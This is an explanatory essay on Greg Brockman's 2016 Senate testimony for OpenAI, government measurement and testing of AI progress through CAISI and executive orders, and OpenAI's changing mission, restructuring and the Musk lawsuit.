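# Greg Brockman's 2016 Senate testimony on OpenAI's mission and government tracking of AI

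## The 2016 hearing and what Brockman told the senators

On November 30, 2016, Greg Brockman testified before a United States Senate subcommittee at a hearing titled "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence". Brockman was a co-founder and the chief technology officer of OpenAI, which released ChatGPT six years later. He had joined from the payments company Stripe, where he was also chief technology officer. OpenAI was then a non-profit research company, less than a year old, with no products and with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as its chairmen. In his written testimony, *Statement of Greg Brockman*, he asked the government to fund more basic research, measure how fast AI was advancing, and coordinate with industry on safety. The statement is an early record of what OpenAI wanted from the government, so it can be compared with what the company and Brockman have said and done since.

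### Why the Senate held a hearing

Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired the Senate Commerce Committee's Subcommittee on Space, Science, and Competitiveness. Gary Peters was its ranking member, or senior Democrat. Cruz said at the hearing that it was the first congressional hearing on AI. His office, in *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, described it more narrowly as the first "focused solely on artificial intelligence", which is a safer claim because it allows for earlier hearings that covered AI among other subjects.

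Cruz's reasons were mostly economic. In his opening statement he cited a forecast by the consultancy Accenture that AI could double annual growth rates by 2035 and raise labor productivity by up to 40 percent. He warned that the American lead was not secure, and that ceding it to China, Russia or others could damage national security as well as commerce. He said Congress would have to consider privacy, and mentioned "potential threats" in general terms. The idea that AI might escape human control came up only later, during questions.

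The Senate Commerce Committee announced the session in *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016), which cited as background a White House report from the previous month, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The report came from the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies. Brockman attributed it to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which manages the Council. The Council's subcommittee on machine learning and AI, formed in May 2016, wrote the report after five public workshops and a request for public comment that drew 161 responses. The report's 23 recommendations covered topics including open government data, self-driving cars, drones, research funding and the monitoring of AI progress.

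The National Science and Technology Council agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that human-level AI was at least decades away. It wrote that long-term concerns about superintelligent machines should have "little impact on current policy". It reasoned that the right near-term policies were almost the same whether or not those fears were justified. The government should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems already visible, and fund research on the longer-term ones. Brockman did not dispute any of this in his statement, and he endorsed the council's report by name on several points.

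### The witnesses, and whether there were four or five

Three people testified alongside Brockman. Eric Horvitz ran Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond and co-chaired the Partnership on AI, a new non-profit group, but he specified in *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence* that he was speaking for Microsoft (Horvitz, 2016). Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, told the subcommittee that he was a former Google vice president in charge of machine learning (Moore, 2016). Steve Chien led work on AI for spacecraft at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. All four witnesses built AI systems or ran organizations that did, and none came from a regulator or a consumer group.

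The fifth name is Andrew Futreal, a professor of genomic medicine at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas. The Commerce Committee listed him in advance, noting that the list might change, and Cruz's office named him among the invited witnesses on the day. He also filed a written statement, *Testimony of Dr. Andy Futreal* (2016), on using patient data to guide cancer treatment. But the Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents computer scientists, named only four people as appearing in its account published the same day, *Senate Committee Examines the “Dawn of Artificial Intelligence”*. Engadget, in *US lead on AI will shrink without more funding and education* (2016), listed four speakers in order, ending with Chien, and Route Fifty (2016) also counted four. Futreal almost certainly submitted his text without sitting on the panel, though none of these accounts gives a reason.

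### The written statement

Brockman began by describing OpenAI as a non-profit whose mission was to build safe, advanced AI and ensure that its benefits were "distributed to everyone". He then turned to Cruz's theme, saying that the United States had a lead in AI "but hardly a monopoly". Chinese teams had that year won the top categories of an image recognition competition led by Stanford, South Korea had declared a billion-dollar AI fund, and Canada, where some of the underlying technology originated, was investing again.

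His first point was that the country should compete on applications of AI and cooperate on open, basic research. He said companies already did this. DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary, had published the methods its software used to learn to play Atari video games, but had kept private its applied work using such techniques to make Google's data centers more efficient. He drew recommendations from this point about money, people and the mix of professions in the field.

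Brockman based his request for funding on two figures. The first was $1.1 billion, the federal government's unclassified investment in AI-related technology in 2015. For the second, he cited Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, for evidence that the best level of basic research funding for society is two to four times actual spending. Firms do too little basic research because they pay the whole cost while everyone shares the benefit. The National Science and Technology Council gave the same range for research and development in general, putting spending at half to a quarter of the optimal level, whereas Brockman applied the range only to basic research. The range is not an estimate for AI in either document. Brockman did not multiply the two figures, which would have suggested a federal AI budget of $2.2 billion to $4.4 billion. He recommended that the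 government "maintain or increase" basic research funding, said he preferred an increase, and gave no target.

At the hearing, Brockman added a comparison that is not in his written statement. According to Engadget, he said the government had invested $1 billion in AI over the past year and the technology industry $8 billion. In support of government funding, he told the senators that industry was doing basic research, "but we cannot do too much of it", as Route Fifty quoted him. *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness*, in The Register, reported that he also said public funding for universities would help stop a few large companies from keeping the knowledge to themselves.

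Brockman wanted more academics trained in AI, because industry was hiring them faster than universities could produce them. He suggested that the National Science Foundation, which funds much American university research, consider letting its grants pay more competitive salaries. He also wanted a wider range of professions in the field, whose members were mostly computer scientists, mathematicians and neuroscientists, and mostly men. He said government could offer more grants for work that joined AI researchers with experts in law, agriculture or philosophy. He supported Computer Science for All, the administration's plan to teach computing in every school, and OSTP's call for a federal workforce with more diverse perspectives on AI.

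Second, Brockman called for public measurement and contests, so that government and the public could tell progress from hype. Researchers had usually scored AI systems on static datasets, which are fixed collections of test examples. He thought this was a poor test for systems that would act in the world and change their surroundings. He proposed new contests closer to real conditions, particularly in robotics, personal assistants and language understanding. The government could design them itself, as the Pentagon's research agency DARPA had recently done with its Cyber Grand Challenge, or support others who did. He also recommended that the government monitor the state of the AI field as a whole, forecast its progress, and predict when significant applications would arrive.

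Brockman also defines his terms in this part of the statement. Narrow AI does one thing extremely well, such as labeling an image, transcribing speech or mastering a computer game. General AI systems would combine many capabilities, solve many tasks, and "improvise new solutions when they run into trouble". The National Science and Technology Council used the same two terms but defined general AI much more strictly, as a "notional future" system at least as advanced as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks, with "a broad chasm" between it and anything then in existence. Brockman's definition doesn't compare AI to people, which is how he could write that the field was already moving from narrow systems to general ones. Yet according to The Register, he told the senators that general AI might be "ten to a hundred years away". The two remarks are hard to reconcile unless the forecast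 was about something like the Council's general AI.

Brockman's third and shortest point was about coordination between industry and government on safety, security and ethics. He said the internet's builders had treated security as an afterthought, and he mentioned the hacking of the retailer Target as one of the continuing consequences. He argued that AI developers should consider these matters as early as possible, and gave two signs that they had begun to. The first was "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper that set out a roadmap for safety research, which OpenAI had worked on with researchers from Stanford, Berkeley and Google. The second was the formation of non-profit groups, including the Partnership on AI and OpenAI itself.

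Only one recommendation follows, under the label "industry dialog". Government would tell AI companies which aspects of progress it needed to understand in order to prepare policy, and the Council's AI subcommittee would meet with industry to track the technology. Companies would learn from those meetings what to monitor in their own work, and would supply government with "the telemetry needed to calibrate policy responses". The recommendation fits its heading slightly oddly, because on safety itself Brockman proposed conversation, which he expected to inform government about how far AI had come. He did not ask the government to test whether any system was safe, or to define what a safe system would be. The National Science and Technology Council had already set industry a similar task, to keep government updated on general progress and on the likelihood of reaching important milestones soon.

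### The senators' questions

Reporters and CRA wrote up the spoken exchanges that week, mostly in paraphrase. The Government Publishing Office published the official hearing record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *The dawn of artificial intelligence* (2017), which readers can use to check exact wording.

CRA reported that Brockman compared the development of AI to that of the integrated circuit and said that the field was at "vacuum-tube level". Vacuum tubes were the bulky, fragile components of the first electronic computers, before transistors and then chips replaced them. Brockman used the comparison to argue for basic research, since AI still lacked its fundamental building blocks. The comparison also implies that much progress was still to come.

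Cruz raised the dangers of AI half as a joke. Route Fifty quoted him asking, in a reference to the *Terminator* films, "does anyone know when Skynet goes online?" According to CRA, he also asked whether Elon Musk was right to worry that AI researchers might be "summoning the demon". Musk was one of OpenAI's two chairmen, but none of the press accounts reports Brockman answering for him. The Register reported that Brockman gave his forecast for general AI and then said it was more important to work on questions that people could answer now, which would help with later ones such as job losses.

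The others were more dismissive of the near-term danger. Moore called existing systems "idiot savants" that could search only the space people prescribed for them. Horvitz blamed Hollywood for much of the hyperbole and said that Skynet's capabilities were nowhere near possible with current technology. But he also thought it useful to imagine bad outcomes to prevent them. According to CRA, the whole panel agreed that the state of the art posed no imminent threat, but that it was time to start thinking about the problem.

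These exchanges took up less of the hearing than later interest in them might suggest. According to CRA, the main recommendation, repeated many times, was federal investment in basic research. John Thune, the Republican who chaired the full Commerce Committee, asked how to win the "talent war", and Moore wanted to train a million school students for the industry. *The Hill*'s *Overnight Tech* report led with Cruz's warning about the American lead and Moore's about the shortage of experts. The legal discussion focused on liability, and whether the programmer or the user is at fault when an intelligent machine makes a mistake. Horvitz described that area as unsettled.

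### What Brockman did not ask for

In his written statement, Brockman did not call for licenses to build or release AI systems, mandatory reporting by companies, outside audits, or a new regulator. The telemetry comes closest, but it would have been voluntary. Engadget paraphrased him as saying that industry, government and academia should coordinate to "establish standards" of safety, security and ethics. That goes a little further than his statement, which does not contain the word "standards", and jointly agreed standards would still fall well short of rules with penalties. He did not argue against binding rules either. He expected "policy responses" to AI but did not say what they might be.

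The omission was in line with opinion in 2016. The National Science and Technology Council reported a general consensus among those who answered its request for comment that broad regulation of AI research or practice "would be inadvisable at this time". They thought the goals and structure of existing regulation were sufficient, and wanted agencies to adapt it where AI made that necessary, as with safety rules for self-driving cars. This is weaker evidence than a poll, since the 161 responses came from people who chose to write in, but it does show that Brockman was asking for about as much as people engaged with the subject wanted at the time.

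In the same report, though, the Council assumed that government would regulate products that contain AI. Federal rules for small commercial drones had taken effect in August 2016, and in September the Department of Transportation had published a policy on automated vehicles that discussed new legal powers it might seek. Brockman also mentioned self-driving cars, but as a technology to measure and as proof that contests work.

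Brockman's proposal for tracking AI also depended on laboratories being willing to disclose their work. He told the senators that the industry labs were "publishing everything they discover", but The Register pointed out that there were no papers from Apple, and none that showed how IBM's Watson or Microsoft's Cortana worked. The National Science and Technology Council had warned that if competition drove commercial labs toward secrecy, monitoring progress might become harder and public concern might grow. Brockman did not recommend requiring companies to report in that case.

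## Government measurement of AI progress

Brockman's case for measurement starts with his point that AI research is easy to sensationalize and that advanced AI "has seemed just around the corner for decades". He was right about the history. The National Science and Technology Council cited a review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, most of which put general AI within the next 20 years.

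Brockman argued that good policy and healthy public debate need clear data on which parts of AI are advancing and how quickly. Researchers were unlikely to assemble that data themselves, since each tends to advance a single area, while policymakers need a view of the whole field. General systems would also need new tests, because image-labeling scores are a poor measure of a system that does many different things.

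These claims make a good case that somebody should measure AI, but a weaker case that it should be the government. Brockman didn't make the usual argument for funding basic research, which here would be that an overview of the field benefits everyone but no single firm has much reason to pay for it. He also didn't say which results should lead to which policy changes, which makes it hard to know what to measure.

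### Three proposals and the White House recommendations

Brockman's three proposals differ mainly in who does the work. Research teams would compete in the contests, government staff would do the monitoring and forecasting, and companies would supply "telemetry".

Brockman's proposals for monitoring and telemetry closely follow recommendations by the National Science and Technology Council. His monitoring proposal corresponds to Recommendation 10, which told the Council's AI subcommittee to monitor developments, report regularly to senior officials, especially on milestones, and consider reporting to the public. His telemetry proposal corresponds to Recommendation 12, which asked industry to keep the government informed of its progress. His proposal for contests has no counterpart in Recommendations 10 to 12. Recommendation 11 was that the government should monitor AI in other countries.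 Brockman proposed nothing equivalent, although he opened his testimony with Chinese, South Korean and Canadian advances.

The Council was also more specific about method, suggesting repeated surveys of experts, prediction markets, and analysis of trends in publications and patents. It collected possible milestones from researchers, such as a robot that could do the full range of housecleaning as well as a person, or an algorithm that could transfer what it learned from one task to many others. It also warned that a large review of technology forecasts had found that those looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. Brockman did not pass on this warning, which casts doubt on his hope of "predicting the onset of significant AI applications", at least the distant ones, and is a reason to measure current progress often.

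### Whether the contests measured progress or caused it

By Brockman's account, DARPA ran a self-driving car race over a 150-mile course in the Mojave Desert in 2004, and the best entrant completed seven miles. In 2007, six of the eleven teams in DARPA's Urban Challenge finished a course in a complex urban setting. Driving in a desert and driving in a city are different tests, so the two results can't be used to calculate a rate of progress. The 2004 result also would not have helped anyone forecast the 2007 one.

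Brockman mostly used the driving races to argue that a measurable goal helps researchers choose which problems to solve. This is plausible, but it makes the results harder to interpret as a measure of AI progress. If a contest draws talent into driving, the results show what a motivated group can do with driving and may not reflect progress in AI generally.

ImageNet, the image recognition competition that Fei-Fei Li and her collaborators at Stanford launched in 2010, provided a consistent measure of progress. In *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, a written statement for a House hearing in June 2018, Brockman put the best accuracy at 75 percent in 2011 and about 98 percent in 2017, compared with around 95 percent for people. The competition also spurred research because its designers had set it beyond the reach of existing systems, and Brockman credited the neural network that won in 2012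 with starting the AI boom. But ImageNet is a static dataset, the kind of test he told the Senate was a poor way to measure modern systems.

Such tests also become less useful once systems score 98 percent, because there is little progress left to measure. Altman (2025), in *Testimony of Sam Altman*, told the Senate that computers once typically took 20 years to beat people at a new benchmark, then five, and now one or two. A government that relied on contests would have to keep commissioning harder ones.

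The difference between measuring progress and causing it is clearer in a less successful contest, Amazon's annual competition for robots that pick items and stow them on shelves. According to Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, it ran from 2015 to 2017 and produced useful information each year about what robots could do. Amazon then dropped it because, as they understand it, progress had been slower than the company hoped. A government trying to separate progress from hype would want to know that progress was slow, so this is a decent argument for a public sponsor.

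### What OpenAI added in 2018

In April 2018 Jack Clark, then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, raised the idea with a House oversight subcommittee. *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2018) drew on his work for the AI Index, a Stanford project that gathers data on the field, and listed gaps in measurement. Self-driving car companies kept their performance figures secret. Robotics had no standard environments for testing. Nobody knew much about where governments and companies were using AI, and there was little coordinated evaluation of whether it was ready for uses such as healthcare. Brockman had used driving as his example of successful public measurement, but public figures stopped appearing once commercial development replaced the races.

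Clark wanted more competitions, including one on the safety and predictability of AI systems. He also wanted long-term funding for measurement. He suggested that one agency could perhaps become "the pre-eminent measurer of AI", and proposed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards and measurement methods. More tentatively, he raised the idea of reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote more than 700 reports on technology for the government between 1972 and 1995. He argued that officials who measured AI themselves would not have to depend on well-meaning witnesses like him.

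Brockman appeared two months later before two subcommittees of the House science committee. In the printed record, *Artificial Intelligence* (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, 2018), he called measurement OpenAI's "primary recommendation to policymakers". In 2016 it had been one of several requests. His purpose had also changed, as he now wanted forecasts so that governments could plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

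Brockman also wrote that AGI would require some form of international coordination, and that measurement was the most practical place to start. Each government that measured AI progress would create a team with good reason to talk to its counterparts abroad, and these teams could align their methods and develop global standards. This is plausible, but it assumes that governments would share what they found, and a government that learned it was behind might just as easily speed up its own AI development.

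When Representative Jerry McNerney asked how this would work in practice, Brockman said that existing agencies were enough. He was encouraged by talk of giving NIST the task, and pointed to a satellite-image contest that a Pentagon innovation unit had already run. Members then sent him written questions about research, malicious use, unsafe behavior, education and bias. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology printed them with his replies, which did not return to government tracking. The closest he came was suggesting that governments create datasets more representative of their populations. He never said which indicators an agency should follow or what the work would cost.

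### A worked example: compute

By then, OpenAI had published its own measurement, a 2018 analysis called *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*. It estimated the computing power, or compute, used to train the largest well-known AI systems, from AlexNet, the neural network that won ImageNet in 2012, to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Over that period, the compute used in the largest training runs rose 300,000-fold. Brockman told the House that it had doubled every 3.5 months, but the analysis now gives 3.4.

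The researchers counted the arithmetic operations in training when a paper gave enough detail. Otherwise, they multiplied the number of chips by their speed and running time, assuming that the chips usually ran at about a third of their maximum speed. They aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three.

The reported 300,000-fold rise and 3.5-month doubling time are consistent. A 300,000-fold rise takes slightly more than 18 doublings, since 2¹⁸ is about 262,000. At 3.5 months each, that comes to about 64 months, or a little over five years. Moore's Law, which Brockman gave as a doubling every 18 months, would have produced only a 12-fold rise in the same time. Even if the estimates for the first and last systems were each wrong by a factor of three, in opposite directions, the doubling time would still fall between about 3.0 and 4.2 months.

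The compute trend was useful to policymakers because it showed that developers were using far more compute each year and were not close to a financial limit. OpenAI thought the largest runs used hardware costing less than $10 million, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. The trend did not directly measure what the resulting systems could do. Altman later suggested as a rule of thumb that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". By that rule, 18 doublings of compute raise intelligence by 18 equal steps, not 300,000-fold, and predicting when AGI will arrive still requires knowing how many steps remain. Brockman admitted that he did not know whether more compute would be enough or whether AGI would need another breakthrough.

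OpenAI's trend, in which compute doubled every 3.5 months, was also an unreliable guide to later growth. Brockman cautiously predicted substantial yearly increases for at least five more years, and he was right. But Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI, finds that training compute for leading language models has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020. That is roughly a 3,000-fold rise over five years, compared with about 145,000-fold at OpenAI's rate. Epoch AI counts only language models, so the two series are not strictly comparable, but anyone who had extended OpenAI's trend would probably have greatly overestimated growth.

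### The changing forecast for AGI

In 2016 Brockman told the Senate that AGI was "ten to a hundred years" away, or between 2026 and 2116. In 2018 he gave no date, but titled a section of his House statement "Why AGI could be developed sooner than commonly expected". By May 2025 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was "confident" that AGI would arrive during President Trump's time in office, which ends in January 2029. Altman contrasted this with Brockman's forecast, but January 2029 is just over 12 years after the 2016 hearing, near the low end of Brockman's range.

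The definition of AGI also changed. In 2018 AGI had to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Altman later called it "a weakly defined term" and described a system that could tackle increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields", which sounds easier to achieve. The forecast window shrank from ninety years to less than four while the definition became vaguer, and none of the three statements named a test to determine whether AGI had arrived. A public measure of the kind Brockman wanted would have helped, at least for holding OpenAI to its own forecasts.

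### The case for monitoring in full

After moving to the AI company Anthropic, Clark wrote the fullest later statement of the argument with Jess Whittlestone, a researcher at Cambridge. They distinguish measurement, which reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement over time. A government that monitored AI could notice, for instance, that offensive uses in cybersecurity were developing faster than defensive ones, and fund more work on defense.

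They propose that governments monitor AI capabilities, harm from systems already in use, the spread of AI through different industries, and the inputs to progress, including compute, data, talent and money. They recommend small pilot projects tied to a definite policy need, because they see an obvious risk that a measurement office will produce figures no policymaker uses. This partly fills the gap in Brockman's argument, as do their reasons for having the government do much of the work itself, which are that it would train expert staff and could set its own questions. They predict that if governments do nothing, lawmaking will be hurried and uninformed, and companies will fund measurement that suits their commercial interests.

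They asked for less than Brockman had in one respect, since they did not want governments to seek privileged access to companies' internal information and thought that published research and commercially available products would mostly be enough. That was more reasonable in 2021 than it is now, when companies test their strongest models before the public sees them. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that if governments cannot see how models are being developed, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous one before officials knew it existed. It calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, and for governments to track progress abroad, as Recommendation 11 had. It also concedes that benchmarks often miss important capabilities, so more reporting would not by itself produce good measurements.

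### What the government built

The federal government created a body for measuring AI and put it inside NIST, as Clark had suggested. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic signed research and testing agreements with the institute in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, and in May 2026 it added agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the agreements cover tests before public release and related research. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft,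 and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

CAISI's work under these agreements is model evaluation, which its director describes as "measurement science". Its staff must have learned something about the direction of the field from forty assessments, but the agreements give them access only to particular models from companies that volunteer. This falls well short of the survey and forecast of the whole field that Brockman proposed.

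The government came closer to compulsory measurement of AI progress under President Biden. His Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans and safety test results to the Commerce Department, and required owners of very large computing clusters to report them as well. These reports could have helped the government track the leading companies. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

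His own June 2026 order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), returned to testing with a narrower purpose. It told agencies to build a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order may not be used to create a licensing requirement. The order does not mention CAISI, although it gives NIST's director a consulting role.

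Brockman had wanted data that would help the public as well as the government tell progress from hype. The order does little for public measurement. Agencies can share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the benchmarks are secret. The White House said on August 3 that it had finalized the voluntary framework, but it did not disclose the document or its testing metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not released the framework in September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

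CAISI's independence is also in question. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had recently asked officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently CAISI under a new name, to report informally to a White House office. An agency that answers to politicians can still measure AI progress accurately, but fewer people will trust its figures.

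### What OpenAI asks for now

The day after Trump signed his order, OpenAI released its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). In it, OpenAI asks Congress to make CAISI permanent, fund it properly, let it hire quickly at competitive pay, and give it access to classified computers. Once CAISI is ready, developers would have to submit the most capable models to it for evaluation before releasing them publicly. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

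OpenAI writes in the plan that testing models at release "may not provide governments with sufficient visibility" into how capabilities evolve. It therefore proposes periodic technical assessments by outside organizations that CAISI would certify. The first priorities would include companies' internal use of highly capable systems and progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. OpenAI says policymakers have no reliable way to measure that progress. It wants CAISI to develop the methods, developers to share their measurements with CAISI, and other countries' AI safety institutes to help build a common approach.

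Much of this repeats the 2016 proposal for measurement and the 2018 proposal for diplomacy, but adds a named agency and some legal force. The scope is narrower than in 2016, when Brockman wanted the government to watch the whole field, including robotics and the arrival of significant applications. The plan's assessments cover a few large developers and the most severe risks. OpenAI would be one of the companies assessed, and it is proposing both what CAISI should measure first and tight limits on what CAISI could do about the results.

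## OpenAI's mission and its commitment to open research

Governments can track AI more easily when laboratories publish their work and have no investors to protect, as seemed true of OpenAI in 2016. Brockman introduced it to the Senate as "a non-profit AI research company" and argued that open research was good for both science and the United States. OpenAI has since changed its structure twice and now discloses much less about how it builds its best models.

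### How the mission changed

Brockman told the Senate that OpenAI's mission was safe, advanced AI with benefits "distributed to everyone". OpenAI went further in its 2016 and 2017 tax filings, which Fortune (2026) reviewed. It wrote that it wanted the benefits to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible", that it did not need to generate a financial return, and that it wanted to share its work openly.

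In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles, which gave its mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Brockman repeated this wording to the House two months later. The new mission is about AGI rather than advanced AI in general, and OpenAI doesn't have to build AGI itself, since it could also fulfill the mission by helping someone else achieve this outcome. Benefiting everyone is also easier than distributing the benefits to everyone, just as a cheap medicine benefits patients who own no part of the company that sells it.

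OpenAI also dropped the word "safe" from its one-sentence mission, although it wrote elsewhere in the Charter that it would try to build "safe and beneficial AGI". It promised there to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. Fortune found that OpenAI later removed safety from the mission in its tax filings. Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who studies non-profits, told the magazine that this would make it hard to hold OpenAI's boards accountable for safety. The mission arguably still implies safety, since an unsafe AGI would hardly benefit all of humanity, but a board can more easily dispute a requirement that isn't stated.

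### From non-profit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI was still a non-profit when Brockman testified to the House in June 2018. He said AGI might create as much value as "100 Microsofts or more", and that he and his colleagues thought returns "beyond some point" should not belong only to a small group.

Nine months later OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary based on that idea. According to Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from a coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's later restructuring, OpenAI believed it needed more capital than it could raise in donations. The non-profit controlled the subsidiary, and OpenAI capped investors' earnings, at 100 times their investment for the first backers. Anything above the caps would go to the non-profit.

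In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to separate its business from its non-profit. A public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public mission, would run the business, while the non-profit would do charitable work in areas such as health care and education. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated changes for most of a year, and the non-profit stayed in control in the version that OpenAI completed in October 2025. Not For Private Gain's *November Update* called the result a substantial improvement on the original proposal, though it left many of the coalition's concerns unresolved.

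The restructuring removed the profit caps, which matters most in the case Brockman had described to the House. If OpenAI became worth 100 times as much as Microsoft, the old structure would have given the non-profit everything above the caps, whereas now it would get roughly a quarter of the value, plus some extra shares. If OpenAI does only moderately well, the non-profit is probably better off than before, because it no longer has to wait for investors to reach their caps.

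### What the non-profit controls and owns

The non-profit is now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the company is OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every member of the company's board and can replace directors at any time. It holds these powers through a special class of shares, Class N, according to Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026). The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell or merge material assets, or create new shares that carry votes on directors.

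The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to halt the release of a model. When the company's directors decide safety and security matters, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked for delays to models.

These formal powers are strong, but nine of the Foundation's ten directors also sit on the company's board, so most of them would have to overrule a company they help direct. OpenAI had agreed to have a second director besides Kolter who served only the Foundation by late October 2026, but had not named one as of September. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help it oversee the company.

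When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26 percent of OpenAI, worth about $130 billion at a company valuation of $500 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. The coalition estimates that if OpenAI issued new shares for all of that money, the Foundation's stake fell to about 22.3 percent, worth $190 billion.

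The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. If OpenAI issued no new shares, that rise would make the company worth over $5 trillion in 2040. OpenAI cites the warrant in reply to critics who think the Foundation got too little. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported that one of these critics, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, argued that a fair deal would have left the Foundation with more than half of the company.

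A stock market listing could again change how OpenAI is governed. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed preliminary paperwork for a listing but had not decided when to list (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion*, citing the *New York Times*, later reported that the company was leaning toward 2027. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N powers and the safety committee's rights would survive a listing.

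A non-profit still controls OpenAI, but Brockman's description of a non-profit research company no longer fits either the non-profit or the company it controls. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in 2026 that the company does the AI research and "ensures safety", and that the non-profit is a "grantmaking organization".

### Brockman's notes and the Musk lawsuit

Taylor and Kolter testified in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a moneymaking business behind his back. The lawsuit also made public Brockman's private notes from 2017, which Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted when she sent the case to trial.

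In September 2017, ten months after the Senate hearing, OpenAI's founders were arguing about how to raise more money and who would control the organization. Brockman wrote that this was their only chance to "get out from Elon" and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In November, he and Altman assured Musk that OpenAI would remain a non-profit. Brockman wrote afterwards that if they were "doing b-corp" three months later, "then it was a lie" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI became roughly a b-corp, or benefit corporation, eight years later.

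The notes show that within a year of his 2016 Senate testimony, Brockman was considering a for-profit company and thinking about what he might earn from it. This doesn't show that he misled the Senate, because OpenAI was a non-profit when he testified and he made no promise that it would remain one. But the notes make his 2018 House testimony look incomplete, because he accurately called OpenAI a non-profit without mentioning that its founders had discussed changing that.

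However, in January 2018 Brockman emailed Musk and others that OpenAI should try to remain a non-profit and that its "fiduciary duty should be to humanity", according to *OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company's For-Profit Pivot*. OpenAI put nearly the same phrase in its Charter three months later. But Brockman also called the moral high ground "our best tool", which suggests his reasons were at least partly tactical.

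Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reported that Brockman testified his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion. That is about 3.5 percent of the company at its March valuation. According to Local News Matters, he had contributed no money for it.

Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI on May 18, 2026. An advisory jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict therefore did not settle whether the founders had broken a promise. Musk had asked for hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status. He said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington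 Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

### The argument for openness

In 2016, Brockman began his case for open research with its benefits to the laboratories themselves. Publishing lets them pool resources and make breakthroughs faster. It also attracts top scientists, most of whom, Brockman wrote, care more about advancing society than getting rich. A company also gives up little by publishing, because whoever invents a technique usually has the expertise and equipment to use it first.

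Brockman also argued that open research benefits the United States. Openness lets researchers move between universities and companies, as Pieter Abbeel did when he split his time between OpenAI and Berkeley. Universities learn which problems matter to industry, and industry learns the latest methods. Openness had also drawn AI research from around the world to the United States. It had attracted many of the Canadian scientists behind the AI boom, and Chinese firms such as Baidu had opened American laboratories and begun to publish. Brockman expected this pool of experts to keep the economic benefits in the country.

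The national argument for open research depends on where researchers live, since anyone can read a published paper. Brockman opened his testimony by citing Chinese teams' wins in image recognition, so he knew that other countries could use open research to catch up. He was betting that a country benefits more from having the researchers than from reading their papers. That was a reasonable bet in 2016, but it becomes weaker as other countries train more of their own experts.

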